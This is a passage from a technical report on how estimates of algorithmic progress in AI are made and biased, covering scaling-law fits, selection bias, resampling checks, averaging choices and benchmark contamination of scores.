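| Least squares on compute and date together | All models | about 0.12 | 20× |

They did not publish a k for the last row. The value of 0.12 follows from their yearly gain of 0.37 points at fixed compute and the rate of 20×.

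They also compared models that had used nearly the same compute and measured how much capability rose over time. The median rise was about 0.4 points a year, which corresponds to 11× a year with k = 0.168, but individual results ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 points a year, or from 1.8× to about 14,000×.

The low figures at the top of the table have the same bias as Anson Ho's comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b. Fitting a single line to models that use different methods makes k too high and the yearly rate too low, so 2.7× to 3.5× is probably an underestimate for this data set. But a single line has the advantage that it can use every model with a compute figure, instead of only 12.

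Ordinary least squares is meant to avoid that bias. It finds the values of k and the yearly gain that best fit all the capability scores. But it can separate k from the yearly gain only if compute and date vary independently, and in these data they mostly rise together.

Suppose that every model lay exactly on trend, with capability rising by 0.55 points a year and compute growing 4.1× a year. With k = 0.22, compute would have contributed 0.31 points a year and methods 0.24. With k = 0.12, compute would have contributed 0.17 and methods 0.38. Both values of k would fit the data perfectly, but the implied rates of algorithmic progress are 3.0× and 24× a year. Only models that depart from the trend, such as small recent ones or unusually large old ones, can help decide between them.

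Real data are not quite so bad. A correlation of ρ between release date and the logarithm of compute multiplies the standard error of k by 1/√(1 − ρ²). At ρ = 0.9 the factor is 2.3, so a researcher would need more than five times as many models to get the same precision as with no correlation.

The yearly gain may also not be constant. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* raises the possibility that some methods help more as compute grows. If so, part of what looks like progress over time is an effect of scale.

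Mertens and colleagues had many more models, and their estimates of shared progress still vary widely. They fitted MMLU-Pro scores (converted to log-odds) to the base-10 logarithm of compute, with separate effects for each developer and for three periods. Dividing a period's effect by the slope on compute gives the gain in orders of magnitude:

gain = 10^(period effect / slope)

Across all 809 models, the last period's effect was 0.692 and the slope was 0.789, so methods shared across the field had improved by 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5×. The midpoints of the first and last periods are about 19 months apart, so this is roughly 3.5× a year.

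The formula gives a gain of 51× when applied to their coefficients for the 61 larger models from major developers, and 1.7× for the 61 smaller ones. The effect for the middle period was 0.702, slightly higher than for the last, so on these figures all the shared progress happened before mid-2024. The standard errors are large enough that this may be noise, but it is still a reason for caution about turning the 7.5× into a steady yearly rate.

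### Why the lowest compute figure is too low

More models would make most of these estimates more precise, but would not remove the error from selecting models by their compute. Models with understated compute are more likely to set a new low, so the figures a researcher keeps will be too small on average, even if the errors in the full data set are evenly balanced. The first model to reach a level is not chosen for its low compute, so the line starts at about the right height and ends too low.

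Suppose there is no progress, and over two years several models reach the same capability with the same true compute. Their recorded compute figures have independent errors of 0.3 orders of magnitude, roughly Epoch AI's "Confident" grade. With ten models, the lowest figure will on average be too low by a factor of 2.9, which looks like progress of 1.7× a year. With 100 models, it will be too low by a factor of 5.7, which looks like 2.4× a year. At the "Likely" grade, with errors of 0.6 orders of magnitude, the false rates are 2.9× a year with ten models and 5.7× with 100.

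So adding models to the same period makes the error worse. A longer period reduces it by spreading it over more years. The error should also be smaller when real progress is fast, since old models with mistaken figures soon stop being the lowest. Scher's lines cover at most about two and a half years, and some cover only a few months, so their error could be considerable.

The method can't produce evidence against progress. Each new low must be lower than the one before it, so the fitted line always slopes downwards.

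The estimates that follow the models with the highest b have the same weakness. Because b = C − k ln F, recording a model's compute as a third of its true value raises b by 0.18, equal to more than seven months of progress at the central rate. Such errors may explain some of the difference between 6× and 9× in the table. Following the most capable models is safer because an error in a compute figure does not affect whether a model qualifies.

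The two approaches can give very different results. In Mertens and colleagues' data, the lowest compute for a fixed score fell by about 8,000×, while the shared gain was 7.5×. Much of the gap reflects real differences in efficiency between models, but errors will also be concentrated among the lowest compute figures in a list of 809 models. Many of these models are fine-tuned versions of others, and Mertens and colleagues often had to calculate compute from the base model's training text alone. A small model with a lot of uncounted fine-tuning would therefore look very efficient.

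Researchers can reduce the problem by checking the figure for each model that sets a new low, as Scher did for some of his models. They can also fit the trend to every model in a capability band, but that measures how fast the typical model improved, not how little compute the best developer needs.

### When better methods go with more or less compute

The scaling law with a time term assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Anson Ho, joint first author of the paper that used it, now says that this is clearly false. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, worked out how the assumption affects the estimate.

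He adds a term ε for how much better or worse a model's methods are than the average for its date. To keep the mathematics simple, he considers only the amount of training text and sets E to zero:

ln L = ln B − β ln D − vt − βε

The true rate of progress, on a logarithmic scale, is v/β. Researchers cannot observe ε, so they leave it out. This does not bias their estimates if ε is unrelated to D. But if developers with better methods also use more text, researchers will attribute to the text gains that came from the methods, so their estimate of β will be too high and their estimated rate of progress too low. If developers with better methods use less text, the estimated rate will be too high.

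Let λ be the average change in ε for each unit increase in ln D among models of the same date, and let g be the yearly growth of ln D. Whitfill's formulas for large samples then simplify to

estimated log rate = (v/β − gλ) / (1 + λ)

as long as λ is greater than −1. The number of models does not appear, so collecting more of them does not help.

For example, suppose methods really improve 3× a year and training text also grows 3× a year. If λ is −0.2, a model with ten times as much text as its contemporaries has methods 63% as efficient as theirs, and the estimated rate is 5.2× a year. If λ is +0.2, the estimate is 2.1× a year.

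The sign of λ is uncertain. Whitfill suggests that firms with the largest data sets may also have the best engineers, which would make λ positive. But a developer with better methods may release the leading model with less text, which would make λ negative. Mertens and colleagues found that developers with larger models tended to be less efficient, which weakly suggests a negative relation, but the result was not statistically significant. Shah's view that xAI and Meta used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods would also imply a negative λ.

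To see how large the error could be, Whitfill ran a simulation with the actual dates and data sizes from the 2024 study. He set true progress in the use of data at 45% a year on the logarithmic scale, half the 90% that Ho and colleagues' fitted coefficients imply, and varied the correlation between ε and ln D. The estimate was 16.5% a year at a correlation of +0.5 and 93%, close to Ho and colleagues' figure, at −0.5. In his summary of the work, *Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, he says the rate could be wrong by up to 4× in either direction, but warns that the exact figures depend on how much he assumed methods vary between developers.

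Whitfill also makes a more speculative argument. In experiments that keep methods fixed, β is about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated 0.04. The logarithm of the yearly factor is v/β, so using the experimental value would make it about nine times smaller. A rate of 3× a year would become 3^(1/9), or about 1.13×, with a halving time of almost six years. Anson Ho calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal", according to Epoch AI.

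The ninefold figure is probably too large, because selection would have to be extreme to explain the whole gap. By Whitfill's formulas, λ would have to be about −0.89, meaning that a model trained on ten times as much text as its contemporaries used methods almost eight times less efficient. Selection that strong would also have inflated the estimate of v. Correcting for it would make true progress negative if training text grew by more than about 12% a year, and it grew much faster.

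Other differences could explain part of the gap. The experimental equation includes E, which makes the remaining loss fall more steeply. However, Ho and colleagues say that adding E to their equation hardly changed the exponents. They think the range of the data is a more likely cause, since about 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, where the different scaling laws are hard to tell apart. Whitfill describes the calculation as very much a first pass.

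A moderate bias is more plausible. In the 2025 data, least squares implies a k of about 0.12, while the average within families is 0.168. A λ of about −0.27 would produce that difference. It would mean that models with ten times the compute of their contemporaries had methods a little over half as efficient. The difference could equally be chance, since the family slopes range from 0.12 to 0.20.

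Mertens and colleagues estimate a separate effect for each developer, so a developer that is always more efficient than its rivals no longer distorts the slope. Differences between one developer's own models can still distort it. Whitfill recommends experiments that assign compute or methods at random, or looking for an outside event that changed how much compute developers used without changing their methods.

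Estimating k from slopes within model families guards more directly against differences in method, because methods do not vary within a family. That is a good reason to prefer the 6× estimate to the 20× estimate from least squares, even though the k behind the 6× estimate comes from only 12 models.

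## How resampling shows dependence on a few data points

Only 12 models determine the slope behind the 6× estimate, and the line that contributes most to Scher's 60× goes through only six models. One unusual model or one wrong compute figure could therefore change either result a lot. Researchers can check for this by re-estimating the rate many times on altered copies of the data and seeing how much the estimate varies.

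### Bootstrap, leave-one-out and cross-validation

In a bootstrap, the researcher draws data points at random with replacement until the resample is as large as the original data set, so some points appear more than once and others not at all. In a large data set, each point is missing from about 37% of resamples. The researcher draws usually 100 or more resamples, estimates the rate of progress from each, and reports the range of the middle 90% or 95% of the estimates as a confidence interval.

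Each resample should go through the whole calculation, up to the yearly rate. Separate intervals for each part of the calculation would not show that errors in one part can offset errors in another, as the errors for parameters and text do in the equation of Ho and colleagues (2024).

In leave-one-out estimation, the researcher removes each data point in turn and re-estimates the rate from the rest. Unlike a bootstrap interval, the results show which point affects the rate most. But if two bad points push the rate in the same direction, removing one leaves the other in the data, so the results can understate their effect.

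Cross-validation tests an equation instead of a rate. The researcher fits the equation to part of the data and measures its error in predicting the rest. An equation that merely follows the noise will predict the rest badly.

Before using these procedures, researchers have to decide what to draw or remove. A good rule is to choose whatever would be new if someone repeated the study.

| What the researcher draws or removes | What the results show |
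|---|---|
| Single models | Whether a few unusual models determine the rate |
| Whole papers, with all their models | Whether a few research teams determine the rate |
| Whole model families | Whether one family determines how much capability appears to rise with compute |
| Benchmarks | Whether the trend in capability depends on the choice of tests |

### Models from the same paper

Ho and colleagues originally collected 14 models from the paper that introduced the OPT language models. If something about OPT's training or testing made one of these models look unusually good, it probably did the same for the other 13. A bootstrap that draws single models would treat them as 14 separate pieces of evidence. Fewer than one resample in a million would contain no OPT model, so the interval would hardly reflect how much the result depends on that paper. If the researcher draws whole papers instead,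 the OPT paper is missing from about 37% of resamples.

In their main analysis, the team dealt with this by keeping at most three models from each paper. As a check, they also kept all the models and estimated the correlation ρ between the errors of models from the same paper. It was about 0.45. For estimating an average, m models with that correlation are worth

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent models. The 14 OPT models are therefore worth about 2.0, and three of them are worth 1.6, so little is lost by dropping the other 11. The team describe the correlation as not very strong, but it is strong enough to make 14 models worth no more than two. The formula is too pessimistic for estimating the effect of scale, because an error that a paper's small and large models share cancels when researchers compare them.

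The team then ran a bootstrap that resampled whole papers. It gave a halving time of 8.1 months, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 13.8 months. The main analysis gave 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The central estimate barely changed, but the fastest rate of progress in the interval rose from 6.3× to 18× a year.

The check was less reassuring in the later version of the paper, for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. With corrected data, Ho and colleagues found 4.5 months (6.3× a year) when they allowed for the correlation and 6.1 months (3.9× a year) in the main analysis. The two intervals overlap widely, and they consider the results consistent.

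### What cross-validation says about the equation

The team combined 15 equations with six settings of a penalty that discourages extreme coefficients, and tested the roughly 90 resulting versions by leave-one-out cross-validation. In the first version of the paper, the preferred equation had a mean squared error of 0.0486 in predicting the logarithm of perplexity, and the best had 0.0485. The team preferred the slightly worse one because it had two fewer parameters and gave a single rate for all three test texts.

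An error of 0.0486 means a typical prediction of perplexity was off by about 25%. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of better methods lowers perplexity by around 10%, so the typical error for one model is about as large as the effect of two years of progress. The errors partly cancel over many models, which is why the team can still estimate a trend. The true error may be a little larger than 25%, because when they left out one model, up to two others from the same paper stayed in the data.

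Equations that predict almost equally well can imply very different rates of progress. One alternative used total compute instead of treating parameters and text separately. It gave halving times of 1 to 5 months, or progress of about 5× to 4,000× a year. Ho and colleagues rejected it as unrealistic and a poor predictor, but by their own figures its typical error was only about 9% larger than the preferred equation's.

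The results also suggest that some of the apparently steady progress came from a single change, the switch to transformers. An equation with no progress over time had a mean squared error of at least 0.063, while the preferred equation's was as low as 0.047. Letting transformers follow a different scaling law from other networks, still with no progress over time, reduced the error to 0.057. The switch could therefore account for more than a third of the improvement in prediction.

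A bootstrap of one equation also leaves out uncertainty about definitions. The team normally counted each piece of training text once, however many passes a model made through it. When they counted every pass, the central halving time on the corrected data fell from 6.1 to 3.0 months, which raises the yearly rate from 3.9× to 16×. This calculation left out about 100 models with no record of how many times they had trained on their text. Including them, with one pass assumed for each, reduced the halving time to 1.7 months, with an interval wide enough to include no progress. The team have a good reason to prefer their usual definition, since each further pass through the same text helps less. When they allowed for this and again assumed one pass where the number was unknown, the halving time was 5.8 months.

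### How the published interval widened

Ho and colleagues gave a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months in their March 2024 abstract, and a 90% interval of around 2 to 22 months in their NeurIPS abstract. A 90% interval should be narrower than a 95% interval from the same analysis, so the change is even larger than it looks. In May 2026, their summary on Epoch AI's website still had the 5 to 14 month figure.

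The table shows the main results in months, with intervals in brackets.

| Estimate | First version, 95% | NeurIPS version, 90% | NeurIPS version, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred equation | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (3.3 to 11.3) | 6.1 (2.4 to 14.8) |
| Several equations together | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 (1.7 to 22.5) | 7.5 (0.9 to 24.6) |
| Preferred equation, drawing whole papers | 8.1 (2.9 to 13.8) | 4.5 (1.5 to 9.9) | not given |

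The NeurIPS paper's abstract and an appendix label the interval of 2 to 22 months as 90%, but the main text labels it as 95%. It must be 90%, because a footnote gives a wider interval for the same estimate, 0.9 to 24.6 months, next to the 95% intervals from the first version.

Much of the widening comes from the abstract reporting a different result. The earlier interval, 5 to 14 months, was for the preferred equation alone. The later one, 2 to 22 months, covers several equations and so includes uncertainty about which is right. The first version also gave an interval of this kind, 1.5 to 17.6 months, but only in the main text.

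Ho and colleagues at first pooled the ten best combinations of equation and penalty, so the same equation could appear several times with different penalties. For the NeurIPS version, they included each equation only once, with its best penalty, which gave disagreements between equations more weight.

They had also rechecked the data and corrected the errors they found. The interval for the preferred equation widened too, from 4.5–14.3 to 2.4–14.8 months, and the change in pooling can't affect that interval. The corrections are the likely reason, though chance may have contributed. With 100 resamples, the ends of a 95% interval depend on the two or three most extreme results at each end. The paper gives the lower end as 2.4 months in one place and 2.6 in another, which correspond to 32× and 25× a year.

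The bug that Whitfill found in the code is probably not the cause, since the NeurIPS version does not mention it and Epoch AI says it made little difference.

The slow end of the interval is much more stable than the fast end. Across both versions, the intervals for the preferred equation and for several equations together have slow ends between 1.4× and 2.1× a year and fast ends between 6.3× and about 10,000×. The fast ends vary so much because a slightly smaller exponent in a resample can give an enormous rate. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the fastest values. Their data are therefore better evidence for a minimum rate of about 1.4× a year than for any particular maximum.

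### Halving times below zero

Ho and colleagues found a 95% interval of −30.6 to 34.8 months without transformers, which includes negative halving times. A negative halving time means that methods got worse, so the required compute doubled in that time instead of halving. At −30.6 months, a developer would need about 1.3 times as much compute each year.

This interval is hard to interpret because a halving time near zero means extremely fast change rather than no progress. As progress slows, the halving time grows without limit, and if methods start getting worse, it jumps to a very large negative number. Taken literally, this interval excludes no progress and includes infinitely fast progress. In the NeurIPS version, the 90% interval without transformers is −11.7 to 8.0 months, which would exclude every rate from no progress up to 2.8× a year.

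Both intervals show that some resamples gave improvement and others gave decline, so neither is evidence against slow progress. Researchers can avoid the problem by finding the interval for the number of halvings per year, which is zero when there is no progress, and converting only the end points to halving times. If the interval includes zero, there is no finite halving time to report for its lower end.

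### Removing one model from a frontier

Scher tested his fitted lines with leave-one-out, which removes one model at a time. After each removal, he recalculated the efficiency frontier (the models that set a new low for compute) and fitted a new line. He recalculated the frontier because removing a model from it may put another one on it.

The table gives the slopes in orders of magnitude a year for the nine thresholds to which he gave weight in his mean.

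| Threshold | Models on the frontier | Slope with all models | Lowest slope after one removal | Highest slope after one removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 1.20 | 0.96 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 3 | 1.85 | 0.06 | 7.01 |
| 15 | 6 | 1.04 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 1.52 |
| 25 | 7 | 2.32 | 1.70 | 2.50 |
| 30 | 5 | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.41 |
| 35 | 5 | 1.41 | 1.33 | 3.98 |
| 40 | 6 | 1.22 | 0.93 | 4.22 |
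| 45 | 6 | 4.48 | 3.52 | 5.32 |

At a threshold of 10, there are only three models, and removing one can move the estimated rate anywhere from 1.15× to about 10 million× a year, which makes that trend line practically worthless. At a threshold of 20, with eight models, the range narrows to between 7.8× and 33× a year.

Having more models does not always make a line stable. The line at 40 has six models, and removing one of them raises the rate from 17× to about 17,000× a year. The removed model was probably the first on the line, from January 2025. The next to reach 40 may have been Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute and came out only a few weeks later. Without the first model, the line would start at a higher level of compute and cover less time, and both changes would make it steeper.

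Scher concluded that outliers were not the main reason for his fast rates, and the table supports him. At eight of the nine thresholds, the slope stays at or above 0.89 (7.8× a year) whichever model he removes. No single model is responsible for the finding that catch-up was faster than 3× a year. The test is much less helpful for choosing between, say, 10× and 60×.

### Shah's objection

Scher repeated the analysis with stricter and looser requirements for the compute figures. At single thresholds, the results ranged from 1.15× to about 19,400× a year, and up to 2.65 × 10¹⁶× when he included Grok 4. Rohin Shah thought this spread showed that the method was unreliable. He was less worried about the small number of models than about how strongly the results depended on choices that should not matter much.

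The most extreme figures come from lines with very few models. The line behind 1.15× has two, and the lines behind 19,400× and 2.65 × 10¹⁶× have three each. The three models behind the largest figure came out within about two months, so converting their trend to a yearly rate raises the two-month growth factor to roughly the sixth power. But having few models doesn't fully explain the extreme figures, because the 30,000× line at a threshold of 45 has six.

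Shah also believed that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving the results. Scher replied that Llama was on the frontier at only one threshold, 25, and was not the most influential model even there. Without Grok 3, the slope at a threshold of 45 was still 3.5 orders of magnitude a year. When Scher repeated the whole analysis without either model, the weighted mean fell from 1.76 to 1.64 orders of magnitude a year, or from 57× to 44×, and the median stayed at 16×.

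Shah accepted that his claim was wrong. He still thought the fall in the mean was considerable, since he attributed it to Grok 3 alone, and he preferred the median because outliers affect it less. Scher did not defend a particular number, but said the results pointed to 1 or 1.5 orders of magnitude a year, rather than the 0.5 he had believed before. Shah agreed, but still expects benchmark scores to make catch-up look faster than it is.

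The median is less stable than this exchange suggests. When Scher included models with unreliable compute figures, it rose from 16× to 70× because Grok 4 made the slopes at the four highest thresholds extremely steep. One or two extreme values have little effect on a median, but it shifts when several slopes move from below it to above it. The weighted mean barely changed, from 57× to 55×, because Scher gave those four thresholds no weight. With only the most reliable compute figures, the median was 13× and the weighted mean 47×.

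### Why the average belongs on a logarithmic scale

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher combined the slopes from 12 thresholds, and the resulting estimate depends heavily on the averaging method.

| How the 12 slopes are combined | Yearly rate |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of the yearly rates | About 2,500× |
| Mean of the logarithms, with Scher's weights | 57× |
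| Mean of the logarithms, with equal weights | 30× |
| Median | 16× |
| Mean of the share of compute still needed after a year, inverted | 10× |

One line accounts for almost all of the arithmetic mean. The slope at a threshold of 45 corresponds to about 30,000× a year, which contributes 2,500× to the mean of the 12 lines. The other 11 lines together contribute about 33×.

The last row converts the same 12 slopes into the share of the original compute a developer needs after a year, which is 0.1 at 10× a year and 0.01 at 100×. The shares average 0.099 across the 12 lines, which corresponds to about 10× a year. This average depends mostly on the slowest lines, because very fast rates all give shares close to zero.

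The same data give 2,500× or 10×, depending on whether one averages the rates or their inverses, and there is no good reason to prefer either method. Averaging the logarithms gives 30× either way, because inverting a rate only changes the sign of its logarithm.

Using logarithms does not remove the influence of outliers. With equal weights, the line at 45 still supplies a quarter of the total. Scher's weights raise the mean from 30× to 57×, mostly because they leave out the slow lines at the top of his scale. Leaving out such short lines is reasonable, but it has a larger effect than removing Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B.

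### Drawing benchmarks instead of models

Ho and colleagues (2025) also tested how much their results depended on the choice of benchmarks by recalculating the growth of frontier capability with 100 random subsets of them. Growth ranged from 0.43 to 0.64 points a year, compared with a main estimate of 0.55, so the upward trend doesn't seem to depend on any small group of benchmarks.

This tests only the trend in capability. To convert that trend into a yearly rate of algorithmic progress, researchers also need the slope k, which measures how much capability rises with compute. With k fixed at 0.168 and frontier compute growing 4.1× a year, the range of 0.43 to 0.64 would correspond to algorithmic progress of 3.2× to 11× a year.

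But k should not stay fixed across subsets of benchmarks, because it depends on the same scores. If a subset stretches the capability scale by 10%, both the yearly rise and k grow by 10%, and the estimated rate stays the same. If a subset changes them by different amounts, the rate could move more than these figures suggest. To test the rate itself, researchers would have to estimate k again for every subset. The range for the capability trend is narrow, but k is less certain than the trend.

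### When the sample is too small to resample

A bootstrap can only reuse the data that researchers already have. If they have very little, its confidence interval will be too narrow, because the data probably don't include the more extreme values that another sample would contain.

A bootstrap of the three Llama families would draw three families at random, with replacement, and average their slopes, which are 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12. The average can't fall outside the range from 0.12 to 0.20. The chance of drawing Llama 3.1 all three times is 1 in 27, or 3.7%, and the same is true of Llama 2. Because a 95% interval cuts off only 2.5% at each end, it would run from exactly 0.12 to exactly 0.20, the lowest and highest of the three slopes.

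The usual formula for the mean of a small, normally distributed sample gives a 95% interval of 0.06 to 0.27. Converted to yearly rates, this interval runs from about 1.9× to 1,500×, compared with 3.8× to 24× for the bootstrap. The 1,500× figure is not a serious possibility, and three slopes are too few to check whether they follow a normal distribution. But the width of the interval shows that data from three families can rule out little without other evidence.

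With five data points, the problem is smaller but still large. For the average of five normally distributed values, a bootstrap 95% interval is typically about 60% as wide as it should be. Many of Scher's lines have five or six points. A bootstrap of his method would have another weakness, because a resample can leave out the most efficient model in the data but can never add a more efficient one that the database missed. The lowest compute in a resample is therefore never below the lowest in the data.

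### Errors that all the data share

More data would make these intervals more reliable, but resampling cannot reveal an error that affects the whole data set, such as contamination or the selection bias that Whitfill described.

Removing one model at a time doesn't help detect contamination that affects several models, because the other contaminated models stay in the sample. The estimates may then agree closely, and a researcher could mistake that for evidence that the estimated rate of algorithmic progress is right.

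Sometimes researchers can identify the suspect models and remove them all at once. Ho and colleagues checked which of their models had trained on the texts used to test them. About 85% had trained on the training portion of a benchmark but not the test portion, about 2% on neither, and the remaining 13% or so on both. Using only the first group, the team estimated a halving time of 5.7 months, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 12.6 months, compared with 6.1 months for the full data.

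The models known to have trained on the test portion were therefore probably not responsible for the measured progress, though the interval is so wide that a moderate effect could go unnoticed. The team could check this only because they could find out what each model had trained on. Most recent models' developers do not publish enough about the training data to repeat the check.

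## How benchmark contamination biases the rate

Contamination is one of several reasons why a model can score higher on a benchmark without being more capable in general.

### Four ways to raise a score

| Cause | What happens | What the extra points mean |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim leakage | The training data contain the test questions, often with answers | An error in measurement, because the model recalls answers instead of working them out |
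| Reworded leakage | The training data contain the same problems in other words | Mostly an error, though part of the gain can extend to new problems of the same type |
| Training on the test task | Developers train on material that resembles the test, such as multiple-choice questions, but not on its questions | A real but narrow skill |
| Selective reporting | Developers test a model in several ways and publish the best score | An error, because the best of several scores is partly luck |

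Only the first two are contamination. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt introduced the term for the third in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025), and they do not consider the practice wrong. Some developers openly add question-and-answer data to pre-training, and others choose their mix of training text by its effect on benchmark scores.

Beren Millidge argues that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from training data that match the tests more closely. He points to Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same design as Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 probably knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008, he says, but nobody tests for that. He argues from experience and gives no measurements. One reader replied that most of the progress did come from data, but that it "still counts".

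Whether a gain from targeting one skill counts as progress depends on the question. If developers target programming, a forecast of when a small group could build a good programming model should include the resulting gain. But a higher programming score is weak evidence that the model has improved at anything else.

Selective reporting inflates benchmark scores. If a model's score varies with a standard deviation of 2 points between test runs, the best of five runs will be about 2.3 points above the average. Researchers who estimate progress can introduce the same error, as Ho and colleagues (2025) did by keeping each model's highest result on a benchmark. Older models have had more time to collect results, so in that dataset the error could inflate their scores more and make progress look too slow.

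Selection can also happen slowly across a whole field. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) warns that when many researchers try to improve on the same benchmark, they end up with methods that suit that benchmark, even if nobody trains on its questions.

### From an inflated score to an inflated rate

In the equation C = k ln F + b (capability score C, training compute F), better methods raise b. Between an older model 1 and a newer model 2, they have reduced the required compute by a factor of

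saving = e^((b₂ − b₁)/k)

Suppose that contamination adds δ₁ to the older model's score and δ₂ to the newer model's. Their compute stays the same, so b rises by the same amounts:

apparent saving = true saving × e^((δ₂ − δ₁)/k)

If contamination inflates both scores equally, the two terms cancel. If it inflates only the newer model's score, the apparent saving is too large. With k = 0.168, the average slope in the Llama families, an inflation of 0.05 points multiplies the apparent saving by 1.35, and 0.10 points multiplies it by 1.8. Even 0.10 points is a small change in score, equal to about two months of progress at the frontier, where capability rose by 0.55 points a year.

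If contamination inflates the measured saving between models released T years apart by some factor, it inflates the yearly rate by the T-th root of that factor. The table shows how many times too high the rate would be.

| Extra inflation of the newer model | 7.5 months apart | One year apart | Three years apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 points | 1.6 | 1.35 | 1.1 |
| 0.10 points | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
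| 0.20 points | 6.7 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

A longer comparison reduces the bias only if the inflation happens once. If the inflation grows by g points every year, the estimated rate is too high by a factor of e^(g/k), however many years the data cover. With k = 0.168, a true rate of 3× would look like 6× if g were 0.168 × ln 2, or about 0.12 points a year, which is about a fifth of the yearly rise in frontier capability.

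Using several benchmarks also helps. Suppose that a tenfold increase in compute raises scores by 10 points. A 5-point lift on a single benchmark then looks like 3.2 times as much compute. If the researcher averages ten benchmarks and only one is contaminated, the average rises by 0.5 points, which looks like 1.12 times as much. Ho and colleagues (2025) had only about seven results per model, and as few as four for some. With four, the same lift would look like 1.33 times as much compute. (Their capability score is not a simple average, so this is only a rough guide.)

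Averaging across benchmarks does not remove the bias when the same cause raises every score. For example, training on multiple-choice questions can improve a model's results on many benchmarks.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested how much of newer models' advantage came from such practice. They took 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and known training compute, 34 from before November 2023 and 22 from that month or later. They split the models there because developers' technical reports began to mention training practices of this kind in late 2023.

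They first fitted an equation for accuracy:

accuracy = guessing rate + α × max(0, log F − c) + θN

Here c is the level of log compute at which models start to do better than guessing, and α is how fast accuracy rises after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute. That advantage was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

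The team then fine-tuned every model on the same task data before testing it again. They used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other benchmarks for multiple-choice tests, and about 600,000 worked problems for mathematics. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and the newer models' advantage on MMLU and GSM8K disappeared. The team also tested the same fine-tuned models on five harder benchmarks, with mixed results.

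| Benchmark | Newer models' advantage, in points | Size of the gap after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH, hardest problems | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Only the gaps on MMLU-Pro and MATH remained statistically significant. MMLU-Pro has ten answer options per question, while most of the fine-tuning questions had four. When the team cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the gap fell from 4.9 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant.

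Two other experiments support their explanation. Fine-tuning only the older models raised their scores by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, close to the advantage newer models had shown. The newer models' advantage also depended on the test's format. On ARC, a set of school science questions, they had no advantage when the team scored each answer by the probability the model assigned to it as a continuation of the question, but they led by 12 points when models had to choose from a list of options. The first kind of scoring also removed their advantage on MMLU. Memorised questions would probably have helped in both formats, so leakage is unlikely to be the main cause.

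### What this means for compute efficiency

The best and worst of the 56 models were about 48 points apart on MMLU. Most of that difference arose between about 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, where scores rose 20 to 25 points for each tenfold increase in compute. The newer models' 7-point advantage was therefore equivalent to roughly doubling compute. The two groups are about 11 months apart on average, so the unadjusted scores imply progress of a little over 2× a year, while the adjusted scores imply almost none.

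The effect can be even larger for methods that use a fixed score threshold. Before fine-tuning, the older models began to beat guessing on MMLU at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. After fine-tuning on 64,000 practice questions, they did so at 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A researcher who looked only at training compute would see a 23-fold gain in efficiency, although the pre-training had not changed.

The adjusted comparison does not show that methods stopped improving. The estimate for GSM8K has a standard error of about 3 points, so the comparison could miss a real gain of 6. Developers also kept many newer models small and trained them for unusually long, which made them cheaper to run but wasted some training compute. Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B with similar compute, although it was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, compared with 29 for the older model. By Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling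 law, a model with that ratio should have needed nearly twice as much compute as a better-balanced one. Matching the older model therefore suggests that methods improved about twofold in nine months.

The correction is also hard to apply to the models that matter most for current estimates. Researchers need a model's weights to fine-tune it in this way, and the developers of most frontier models do not release them. The correction is practical for open models, since fine-tuning all 56 took about 10,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips.

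### When test questions leak verbatim

Researchers can measure the effect of leakage by adding test questions to training data on purpose. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, did this with seven benchmarks and withheld 10,000 questions for comparison. A model with 774 million parameters scored 49% on the withheld questions and 65% on questions it had seen four times. From this, they infer that a single copy could add as much as 3 points.

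Those models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Further training on new text can remove the effect completely. In a model with 124 million parameters, 12 copies of each question added 18 points when the model was trained on twice the usual amount of text, but the gain was no longer detectable at 15 times the usual amount. When the team added questions partway through training OLMo-7B, a fully open model, its accuracy rose by 17 points. The first 13% of the remaining training removed 87% of that gain.

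Many recent models are trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, so leakage early in their training may matter less than it did for older models. This would make the estimated rate too low. But leakage late in training leaves little time for forgetting. In an experiment in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a model fine-tuned on data that included three copies of six whole benchmarks scored an average of 10.8 points higher than one fine-tuned on clean data. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can also widen the lead of a model contaminated in pre-training, without a matching gain on an outside benchmark.

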